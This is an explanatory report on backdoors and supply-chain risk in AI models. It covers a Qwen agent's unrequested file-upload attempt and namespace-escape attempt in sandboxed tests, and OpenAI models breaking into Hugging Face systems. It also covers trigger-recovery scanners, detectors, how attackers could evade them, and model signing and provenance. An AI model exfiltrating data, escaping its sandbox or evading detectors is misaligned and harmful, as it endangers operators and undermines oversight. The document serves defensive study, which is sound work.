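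Le Recul reports that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, observed related behaviour in the smaller Qwen3.8-27B but found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to steal sensitive data. The related behaviour fits either explanation, because two models from the same developer might share a training environment or a backdoor. Results from other developers' models would be more informative. If an American model sometimes tried to upload files to an American cloud service under the same conditions, the behaviour would look like a general fault of agent training. Cohere has published no such comparison, even for its own models.

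Comparing the file with the developer's original doesn't help, because this file is the original. Deliberate backdoors are possible, as Minnich and colleagues showed with coding agents, but those researchers knew the trigger, and nobody has identified one in this case. Alibaba is in the best position to investigate, since it could search its training data for the test string and the address. Finding both in ordinary practice runs would almost settle the question in favor of a training fault, though outsiders would have to trust Alibaba's search.

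Alibaba had not explained the upload attempt by the end of October. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company was not immediately available for comment outside business hours. Le Recul found no reply from Alibaba to The Register or VentureBeat.

The companies that did comment have products to sell. Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its models to governments, which may buy more of them if they distrust Chinese ones. Its post promotes its own models and asks governments to clarify their restrictions on Chinese AI. Check Point sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from worry about agents whichever explanation is right. But Cohere also released a trace and a script that others could examine. An initial sceptic who examined them told TechCrunch there was strong evidence that Qwen can invent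 suspicious web addresses, but found no sign that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

### How many calls a test needs

A behaviour this rare will almost always escape ordinary testing. Suppose it has the same probability p on every call, independently of the others. The chance of making n calls without seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester must make enough calls to bring that down to 5%:

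(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000

A company that tested the model on 1,000 calls before adopting it would have about a 1% chance of seeing an upload. Cohere reports fewer than one upload in 100,000 calls, so even 300,000 calls may not produce one. The rate is also uncertain. If Cohere's estimate is based on a single upload, the true rate could plausibly be more than five times as high, or a fortieth as high.

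Comparing models takes many more calls than seeing the behaviour once. If Qwen did this once in 100,000 calls and a competitor once in 200,000, a tester would need nearly five million calls to each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A few thousand calls to a competitor without the behaviour would be almost no evidence that its rate is lower.

The calculation assumes that every call is equally risky, which is probably wrong. Cohere's rate is an average over many tasks, and the upload may be far more common on tasks about malicious downloads. The one clean rerun can't rule this out, because even if this task led to an upload one time in ten, a single rerun would have a 90% chance of producing no upload.

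Running the same task from the beginning 1,000 times would take little compute and would answer Wes's objection. If the model never attempted an upload, the rate on that task would very likely be below 0.3%. If it attempted one even once or twice, the task would be a much better place to look for the cause than the model's general behaviour. The choice of tasks matters even more for a backdoor with a hidden trigger.

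Companies that use agents heavily will run these trials, even unintentionally. Cohere calculates that up to 100 such uploads could occur each week in a service whose agents take 10 million turns a week. The service would pass 300,000 turns in about five hours. But the company running it would learn of the uploads only if it logged what its agents tried to do, including the attempts that failed. Cornelißen notes that Cohere detected the Qwen attempt only because it could see the blocked call.

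### Bans by country of origin

Some buyers respond by refusing models from countries they distrust. In the week before Bot Mutiny's report of 27 October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many private companies had similar rules long before. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in Willison (2025), people greatly underestimate how many businesses can't use Qwen or DeepSeek models, even on their own hardware, because the models are Chinese.

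Willison traces the problem to secret training data. Without access to that data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes. A ban therefore has an advantage because it doesn't require proof of intent, which outsiders may never obtain. That may be reason enough for a defence ministry to ban a model if it worries about a hostile government's influence over the developer. A ban also addresses harms that don't involve the network, such as subtly insecure code or a slight bias in favour of one supplier.

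Such a ban is poorly aimed as a response to the Qwen incident, though, because the American order names DeepSeek and would not have removed an Alibaba model. Such rules are also often unclear about what they cover, and Cohere has called on governments to state whether their restrictions apply to models running on government computers. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. A ban on only Alibaba's own releases would miss most of these, and extending it to all of them would require agencies to know what every model they use was derived from.

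Such a ban would also be expensive. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, according to figures that Cohere cites. The ban would not protect buyers from several of the attacks in earlier cases. Cline's agent ran on an American model, and an attacker who puts poisoned text on the web can reach developers in any country. If the upload came from careless training, developers elsewhere could make the same mistake. Without a comparison, nobody knows whether Qwen is any worse than its competitors.

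### Limits on network access and permissions

Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload although nobody knew its cause, and would have done so whether the cause was a backdoor, a training fault or a prompt injection. Cornelißen therefore considers the question of intent nearly irrelevant to anyone running an agent, and recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those the task requires.

The other measures on Cornelißen's list respond to behavior Cohere saw in the model. Operators should block the address that hands out cloud access keys, because the model kept writing that address in the prefilled tests. They should also turn off a Linux feature that lets ordinary programs create private spaces in which they have administrator rights. The model tried to use this feature in a separate test after the container refused a request. Test environments should hold no real credentials, and a monitor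 should check the tool calls themselves, since a reasoning trace is, in Cohere's words, "not a security boundary."

Wes suggests starting with a single agent that is supposed to work offline and checking what it can reach. If an agent that writes detection rules can upload files, its operator should remove that ability and confirm that the agent can still do its job. The restriction barely affects this kind of work. Someone who uses the model only for chat, with no tools, has even less to do, because the model can't upload anything.

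Limits are harder to set for agents that need the internet. A company that keeps its files on a large cloud service might approve the service's whole domain, and an agent could then upload to a stranger's bucket there. The rule has to allow only the company's own storage. Limits also have to cover less obvious channels, such as the DNS lookups that JFrog's backdoored model used to leak a password.

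Wes recommends not giving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next broad authority until somebody has investigated further, and adds that a company may need to replace a model as well as restrict it. One unrequested upload is enough to justify closing a connection that the task never needed, but replacing the model is worthwhile only if the alternative is safer. Showing that would require the comparison that Cohere has not published. Replacement is still the better option when the danger is in the agent's finished work, because no network rule can stop an agent from delivering flawed code to the person who asked for it.

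## Scanning and testing models for backdoors

A company can test a downloaded model for backdoors before giving it any authority. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that recovers triggers from the model. It detected 36 of 41 models with the simplest kind of backdoor, a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Detectors for agents have a weaker record. Boisvert and colleagues tried one that caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and 100% on another.

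### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Repeating a benchmark won't expose a backdoor if none of its questions contains the trigger. A behaviour like the Qwen upload is easier to find, because enough calls would probably reveal it.

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, covers more situations. But testers concentrate on prompts that seem likely to cause trouble, and a trigger can be any phrase at all. The trigger in Microsoft's main test is five tokens long, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. The number of possible five-token phrases is:

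32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

At a million guesses per second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this search by using the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning data. The models they tested reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, often from memory. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words. On average, 42% to 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

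Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins those that overlap. Only fragments from the largest group move to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

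score(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

A lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

- A is attention, a measure of how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate inside the model. A real trigger lowers it, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. A model choosing between 1,000 equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 10 bits, and one that is certain has an entropy of zero. A trigger that forces a fixed response brings H close to zero.
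- D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. It falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different one.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect backdoors that trigger a fixed response, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. The questions should all have different answers, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it reports any candidate that at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

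A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, although other models needed more of it.

The scanner needs the model's files, but not its training data, a clean copy for comparison or any further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say it needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is only partly true, because the final test and the weights in the score differ between backdoors that produce fixed responses and those that produce insecure code. A defender could run both versions, but would need a new test to detect a backdoor that makes an agent leak data while finishing its task.

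### What the scanner caught and missed

The researchers backdoored 45 models themselves and took two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
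| Fixed response | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 2 of 3 |

In two of the five missed fixed-response models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the trigger was among them, but pieces of the malicious response scored better and replaced it.

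The absence of false alarms is encouraging but says little about the true rate, because 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row:

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. The paper reports no false-positive rate for the insecure-code test.

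The backdoors were also easy to extract. The researchers varied the model, the training method and the random seed, but always poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples. Boisvert's and Hu's attacks worked with far smaller shares, and a model may memorise poisoned examples less strongly when they make up less of its training data. A model whose neurons were edited directly, as in the Lazarus attack, may have very few poisoned examples to reproduce.

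Microsoft also says in its plain-language account that the scanner may miss triggers added as fingerprints to identify copies of a model, and that the researchers have not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The paper focuses on fixed triggers, so the scanner could miss a backdoor that responds to a topic or situation.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on such a backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the subject. That text would not have set off the backdoor, because it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone. The test used one sampling setting, while Microsoft uses 510, so it did not test the full scanner. But even if the model wrote about the topic more often,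 the second step would have no exact wording to find.

The scanner can also miss backdoors in agents. Its simple questions come without tools, so they would not activate a backdoor like JFrog's, which depends on a particular tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the scanner also doesn't inspect an agent's stored memory or the software around the model.

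### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Microsoft's scanner examines a model before anyone uses it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a detector that instead checks for the trigger while the model is running. The detector needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base model.

The detector subtracts one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

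The detector then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table of numbers into separate directions and rank them by size. The largest directions in ΔW tend to correspond to behaviours that the fine-tuning added. By default, the detector keeps the 40 largest for each layer.

To calibrate the detector, the operator runs ordinary text through the model. The detector measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction and records the lowest and highest values. It later flags any input that produces a value outside these ranges, on the theory that a trigger pushes the activity to an extreme that ordinary text never reaches.

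This worked well on chat models with a backdoor that switched off their safety rules. The detector flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations in eight of nine groups of models, with a false-positive rate below 1%. It flagged 67% in the ninth group, a result that the paper's summary of "93% to 100%" leaves out. Zhong and Raghunathan think the trigger words were too common in the calibration text, so the detector had recorded them as normal. The detector did much better with different trigger words.

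Boisvert and colleagues then tested the detector on their backdoored agents. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena, so its alarms on WebArena could not distinguish attacks from harmless tasks.

They attribute this to the calibration data. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000 examples, mostly of general tool use, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal. That explanation is convincing for τ-Bench but less so for WebArena, where the 10,000 calibration examples came from the same simulated websites as the test.

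The size of the calibration set may also matter. Suppose the detector has seen n items of the same kind. The latest has a 1/n chance of being the highest on any one direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about:

2t ÷ n

A model with 30 layers has 1,200 directions at the default setting. With 10,000 calibration items, the formula guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 24%, and with 1,000 it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take 240,000 items. Actual rates can be far below the guaranteed limit, as they were for the chat models, but the formula holds only if later tasks resemble the calibration text.

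A company could calibrate the detector on its own agent's work, though Boisvert and colleagues did not test this. If the trigger already appears in that work, the detector will treat it as normal, which would be a serious problem with Hu's company-name trigger.

### Checking adapters before deployment

An adapter is easier to examine because its file contains the change to the base model. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. The approach addresses the common situation where a company trusts the base model but gets the adapter from someone else.

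*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes another method for the same job that doesn't require running the model. It calculates statistics from the adapter's weights, using the same kind of decomposition as Watch the Weights, and compares them with those of adapters known to be harmless. The researchers tested it on three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 harmless adapters for calibration and 100 poisoned ones for each model. Some triggers were rare words and others depended on context. The method cleanly separated the poisoned adapters from the harmless ones on all three models.

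This is promising because a model hub could check thousands of files with little compute. But the test used harmless and poisoned adapters matched to each base model. Adapters on a public hub come from many people using different data and settings, and that variety could hide a backdoor or make a harmless adapter look suspicious.

### Detecting a backdoor from an agent's behaviour

A company can also look for unusual patterns in what its agent does. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) trained classifiers on 1,198 recorded runs from six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half of the runs contained an attack. The classifiers used 51 features of each run, such as how long the steps took, which tools the agent used and how much data it produced.

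A classifier trained and tested on the same model was right 92.7% of the time on average. On the other five models, accuracy fell to 49.2%, about the same as chance. Models behave differently, so what looks suspicious in one may be normal in another. When Sanna trained a single classifier on all six models and included the model that produced each run as an input, accuracy rose to 90.6%. A company that changes its agent's model would therefore need to record new runs and retrain its detector.

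Timing was among the features that varied most between models, but each model ran on different servers. Sanna acknowledges that the servers may have caused some of the difference.

We can infer little from these results about backdoors in weights, which Sanna excluded from the study. The attacks labelled as data poisoning were malicious examples placed in the agent's context, and the others came from compromised tools. Sanna also kept only attack runs in which at least two features differed measurably from normal, which left out the attacks that would have been hardest to detect.

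### Lessons from the TrojAI competitions

In nearly all of these studies, the detector's developers also chose the models to test it on. The US intelligence research agency IARPA reduced this problem in its TrojAI programme, announced in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The models included image classifiers, game-playing systems and, later, language models.

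*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It was fast and did best on small models when the detector had known examples to compare against, the same favourable conditions as in the adapter study. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find the trigger, needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

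Methods rarely transferred from one kind of AI to another without substantial extra work. The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that association. A detector can therefore find a real trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with.

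Reese and colleagues call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for language models. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on their report. The scanner uses a form of trigger inversion that searches only the text a model has memorised, which makes it feasible to find fixed triggers in models of up to 14 billion weights. Reese and colleagues' pessimism still seems justified for triggers that are abstract concepts or conversational situations.

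They also consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. *Ghost Hunt*, published by Harabor, Ye and colleagues in November 2026, reported an attempt to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adjusting their internal activity as they ran. An adjustment made without knowing the trigger did no better than a random one. One derived from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. The paper also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage such adjustments do to a model's written answers. When a scan finds a backdoor in a downloaded model, the simplest response is to use a different model.

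### False alarms among 10,000 models

Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names mark them as uncensored versions. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models and 10 of them have a backdoor. The scanner detects 90% of backdoors and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

true alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The scanner flags about 109 models, of which only 9, or roughly 8%, have a backdoor. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flagged models are clean because clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 999 to 1.

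The scan is still useful because the company now has 109 models to examine closely instead of 10,000. Among the models that passed, about one in 9,900 has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 at the start. But a clean result is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect. If it misses every backdoor triggered by a topic, passing the scan is no evidence against those.

A second detector with the same error rates could reduce the 109 alarms to about 8 true ones and 1 false one, if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. But if both examine attention patterns, for example, the same harmless phrase might trigger a false alarm in each.

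The effort needed to rule out a false alarm also depends on what the detector reports. Microsoft's scanner reports the candidate trigger, so a reviewer can add it to a few prompts and see what the model does. A detector that gives only a score for the weights leaves the reviewer with much more work.

Monitoring a running agent produces far more alarms, because every session is a new test. Sanna considers 10,000 sessions a day, of which 1% contain an attack. At the combined classifier's error rates, the company would catch about 93 attacks, miss 7 and have to review about 700 false alarms every day.

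### Testing a model through an interface

Many companies use a model only through a provider's service, sending text and getting text back. Without the model's files, they can't run Microsoft's scanner or compare weights.

Zhong and Raghunathan's results give some idea of how much detection is lost when a detector uses only a model's inputs and outputs. In Watch the Weights, they compared their detector with BEAT, which has this limitation, on five backdoored models. At a false-positive rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered prompts. Their detector caught at least 98.7% on each model, with fewer false alarms. BEAT's developers had reported better results, but they measured false alarms on 100 short prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan used more varied text that included jailbreaks.

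Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar gap with ICLScan, another method designed for models behind an interface. They gave it the exact malicious response to look for, an advantage a customer wouldn't have. It still detected at most two-thirds of the models in any of the four families they compared, and none in one family.

The customer can still test the model on tasks that contain the customer's name, file paths or a future date, using the deployed agent's tools and instructions. The provider may also replace the model at any time, and testing one version can't show whether the next has a backdoor.

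An agent's tools usually run on the customer's side, even when the model doesn't, so the customer can log and check every action. One way is to have another model judge them. Another version of Boisvert and colleagues' paper includes results for this approach:

| Judge | Attacks caught, WebArena | False positives, WebArena | Attacks caught, τ-Bench | False positives, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
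| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

On WebArena, two of the judges did far better than the guardrail models that had screened the training data. On τ-Bench, where the agent's ordinary work involves personal details, none of the judges was usable. Results don't improve with the size of the judge, so a company would have to test each judge on its own agent's tasks.

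The provider has the weights, so it could scan the model itself or let an outside auditor do so. The customer would then have to trust the provider to answer its requests with the same model that was scanned.

### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these tests used backdoors whose makers had not tried to avoid detection. An attacker who publishes a model can run any public scanner on it first and keep changing the model until it passes.

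Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-misses, so that a partly recovered trigger would no longer set it off. Their scanner would probably still have made 25 of its 36 fixed-response detections, because in those its best candidate matched the trigger exactly. Triggers without fixed wording are a more serious threat. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Although their methods assumed knowledge of what the backdoor did, they worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

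Sanna warns that an attacker who knows which behavioural features a classifier uses could also make the malicious steps match an agent's normal timing and choice of tools.

Evading a scanner takes effort, though, and not every attacker can attempt it. An attacker who plants poisoned text on the web has no access to the finished model until its developer releases it, so they can't check beforehand whether the model has memorised their documents or whether a scanner would find the trigger. A developer's own scan before release is therefore likely to be more useful against outsiders than against a dishonest publisher, if it can detect backdoors learned from a small share of the training data.

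## Signatures, bills of materials and training records

A company that can't find a backdoor by testing a model can still ask where the model came from. Agencies from eight countries recommend this in guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. Records of origin work well for detecting a file that somebody replaced after release, but much less well for detecting tampering before release. In June 2026, for example, attackers who had taken over a company's publishing process released more than 90 malicious versions of its software, all with valid records.

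### What the eight-country guidance asks for

The other agencies are from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Their guidance lets each organisation decide which measures matter most.

Buyers should ask suppliers for an AI bill of materials, prefer publishers that describe their training data, and write security duties and a right to audit into contracts. They should also keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. Developers should hold outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and store weights in formats that can't contain code. The guidance also favours reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that others can build it and compare the result.

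The agencies recommend checksums (hashes used to check a file) and digital signatures, but warn that these detect only changes made after the source published the data. Poisoned web text, for example, is already in a dataset when somebody calculates the first hash.

The guidance's advice on disrupting malicious changes to a model looks optimistic given the experiments. It lists compression and fine-tuning among its "effective techniques", but one of TrojanMaxxing's backdoors survived compression, and Boisvert's survived clean fine-tuning. The guidance also reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, but describes no case where this gave a working agent a backdoor.

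### One model from dataset to deployment

Suppose a laboratory trains an open-weight model, a volunteer compresses it to run on ordinary computers, and a company uses the compressed copy in its email assistant.

The simplest record is a hash. Changing a single weight changes the file's hash, so the company can check that its copy matches the one the volunteer listed. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) points out that a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, not that it was ever the right file. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it too.

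A signature makes that harder, because it ties the hash to a key or account that only the publisher should control. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, maintains a signing standard for models with contributors from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. A model is usually a folder of files, so the publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The manifest also covers the chat template, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious template.

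Many publishers sign with Sigstore, a service that lets them use an existing account instead of guarding a signing key for years. Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a public log, according to *Sentry* (2025). Users still have to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own name. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM address.

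Some large publishers already sign their models. Nvidia has signed everything it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF has worked with Google to add signing to Kaggle, Google's model hub. Current signing rates on Hugging Face are less clear. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing there before Nvidia began signing its models, and nobody seems to have repeated the count.

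When a volunteer compresses a laboratory's model, the laboratory's signature doesn't cover the new file. The volunteer can sign that file, but could sign a backdoored one just as easily. To confirm that the file came from the laboratory's weights, somebody has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information to recreate its files exactly. All of them left out the build environment (such as the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. The files can often be reproduced when these details are supplied. Liu and Tsai did this for four Qwen repositories and recreated seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor.

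An exact match matters because a checker who tolerates small differences could miss an attacker's changes. Legitimate copies made on different machines can differ slightly, and in Liu and Tsai's tests, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random without standing out from this variation. For comparison, TrojanMaxxing's agents altered less than 0.03% of each model's weights. A single compiler setting removed the variation, producing identical files on every platform tested, and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse on a standard measure.

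Even an exact match doesn't show that the laboratory's original weights are free of backdoors.

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was produced. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that, for ordinary software, it names the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated job that built the release. For the email assistant's model, it could name the laboratory's weights, the compression tool and the settings. Liu and Tsai describe a draft standard that records hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the tool. But none of the specifications they examined requires a link to the calibration data that many compression methods use.

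An AI bill of materials lists the base model, datasets and software that make up a system. It covers more than signatures or training records do, but it is weaker evidence because its entries are only its author's claims. Many models lack even the basic entries. Of the 1.92 million Hugging Face models that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined, 29.6% named a base model in their metadata and 7.1% named a training dataset.

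A full training record would contain the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and intermediate checkpoints. Model hubs don't normally offer anything like this. OpenSSF notes that the hubs don't indicate whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended to train.

| Record | What a valid one shows | An attack that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one somebody recorded | Poison added before anyone recorded the hash |
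| Signature | The named publisher signed this file | A backdoor that the publisher planted or missed |
| Build attestation | A particular job produced the file | A malicious release from a hijacked job |
| AI bill of materials | The supplier named these components | A poisoned dataset listed under its correct name |
| Full training record | The developer reports using this data and these settings | Poison that nobody recognises in the data |

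### Valid attestations on the Miasma worm

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of JavaScript packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. The malware, a worm called Miasma, ran when a developer installed one of the packages. It stole passwords and access keys, then used them to spread to other packages. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages and more than 90 malicious versions, and found that their attestations were authentic.

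BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs the attack from GitHub's activity records and Sigstore's public log. The attacker controlled a maintainer's GitHub account. Red Hat's main branch, the official copy of the code, accepted only reviewed changes, so the attacker made temporary branches and put a fake release job in each, with the same file name as the real one. The npm registry checked the repository and the file name but not the branch, so it accepted the releases. The release process then automatically generated a signed attestation for each package.

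Those attestations were accurate and named the temporary branches, one of which had existed for about a second. Anyone who compared the branch name with Red Hat's usual release branch would have noticed the problem, but npm did not check it. BoostSecurity says customers typically don't check it either, and only look for an attestation from the expected repository.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that somebody used a compromised GitHub account to make unauthorised changes. How they got the account is still unconfirmed, though BoostSecurity suspects malware on the maintainer's computer. BoostSecurity had no access to Red Hat's npm settings, so it inferred them from the fact that releases from arbitrary branches succeeded.

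Attackers had already done this in May 2026, when they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages through the release process of TanStack, another JavaScript project. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid attestations. The same thing had happened on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, in December 2024. Nesbitt reports that the first malicious releases of the Ultralytics package came out of the project's own release job with valid attestations.

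None of these attacks is known to have altered a model's weights. But a laboratory that releases models through an automated job could have the same weakness, and an attacker who took over that job could publish backdoored weights under the laboratory's name. BoostSecurity recommends allowing releases only from a protected branch and checking the branch named in each attestation. npm can also hold a release until a maintainer approves it. These measures would have stopped the Miasma releases, but they would not stop an attacker who persuaded a reviewer to accept a malicious change.

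Later the same day, the attackers added files to Red Hat's repositories that would run when a developer opened the code in a particular editor or started a coding agent such as Claude Code in the repository. Removing the packages from npm did not remove these files. The agent's software would run them without the model reading an instruction or deciding anything, so a cleaner or more cautious model would not have helped.

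### Reused account names and swapped models

An attacker can sometimes replace a publisher's model without breaking into the publisher's account. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, an attacker can register the same account name and upload a different model at the old address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "model namespace reuse" and found that it affected Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms and thousands of open-source projects, because their software fetched models by name alone.

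Transferring a model to a new owner can create the same vulnerability. Hugging Face normally redirects the old address to the new one, but SC Media reports that the redirect ends if the original owner deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name and uploads a model with the same name as the original. The old address works throughout, so users have little reason to notice the change.

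Unit 42 tested this on a model that Google's Vertex AI platform still listed as verified after its author had deleted their account. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers registered the account name and uploaded a model containing malicious code, which gave them access to the machine that Vertex AI used to run it. An attacker could deliver a model with a backdoor in its weights the same way, and the backdoor would be harder to detect because it would run no code when the model loaded.

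A company can prevent this by requesting an exact version of a model and checking its hash. A signature also helps if the company checks it against the original publisher's identity, but not if the software accepts a signature from whoever owns the account now.

A model can also change after the company has checked it. Vertex AI copies an uploaded model to a storage folder before deploying it, and Unit 42 found that an attacker could exploit the way the platform named these folders. VPN Central's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison ML Models* describes how the attacker predicts the name of the victim's folder and creates it first, in their own account. The victim's software then uploads the model there, and the attacker's program swaps the file before Vertex AI loads it.

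A hash check at download would not catch this swap, because the victim downloaded a good file. The check has to come after the last copy, on the machine that loads the model, and the reference hash has to be somewhere the attacker can't edit, such as the register of approved models that the eight agencies recommend. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes software that automatically checks the hashes of downloaded files, with signature verification as a separate step. A company that reaches its model through a provider's interface has no file to hash. Special hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, if the provider offers it.

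Attackers can also target the hub itself. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, according to Fortune (2026). They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code while Hugging Face was processing it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder altered public models or datasets. Outsiders can check this themselves for a signed model, because an intruder with enough access could replace both a file and the hash that the hub displays, but could not produce the publisher's signature.

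### Searching the training data for a trigger

Banerjee's proposal to run the training set back through the finished model requires an unaltered copy of the data. A developer could hash each part of the dataset as it arrives and store a signed list of the hashes where the training team can't change it. If someone later deleted the poisoned documents to hide an attack, the remaining data would no longer match the list.

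The search could work because a poisoned document may contain the trigger and so set off the behaviour it helped to teach.

Running the model over its whole training dataset again would take a large but not unreasonable amount of computing. For each piece of text in training, a model first makes its predictions and then works out how to change its weights, and the second step takes roughly twice as much computing as the first. Repeating only the first step would therefore take about a third of the computing used for the original training, plus whatever is needed to generate and check the model's responses.

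Hu's single-run success rates for the rare trigger in the largest model, 1.8% with 500,000 poisoned documents and 0.07% with 2,500, give a rough idea of what such a search might find. If the documents themselves set off the backdoor as often as the test prompts did, one pass through the data would produce this many malicious commands:

500,000 × 0.018 = 9,000

2,500 × 0.0007 ≈ 1.8

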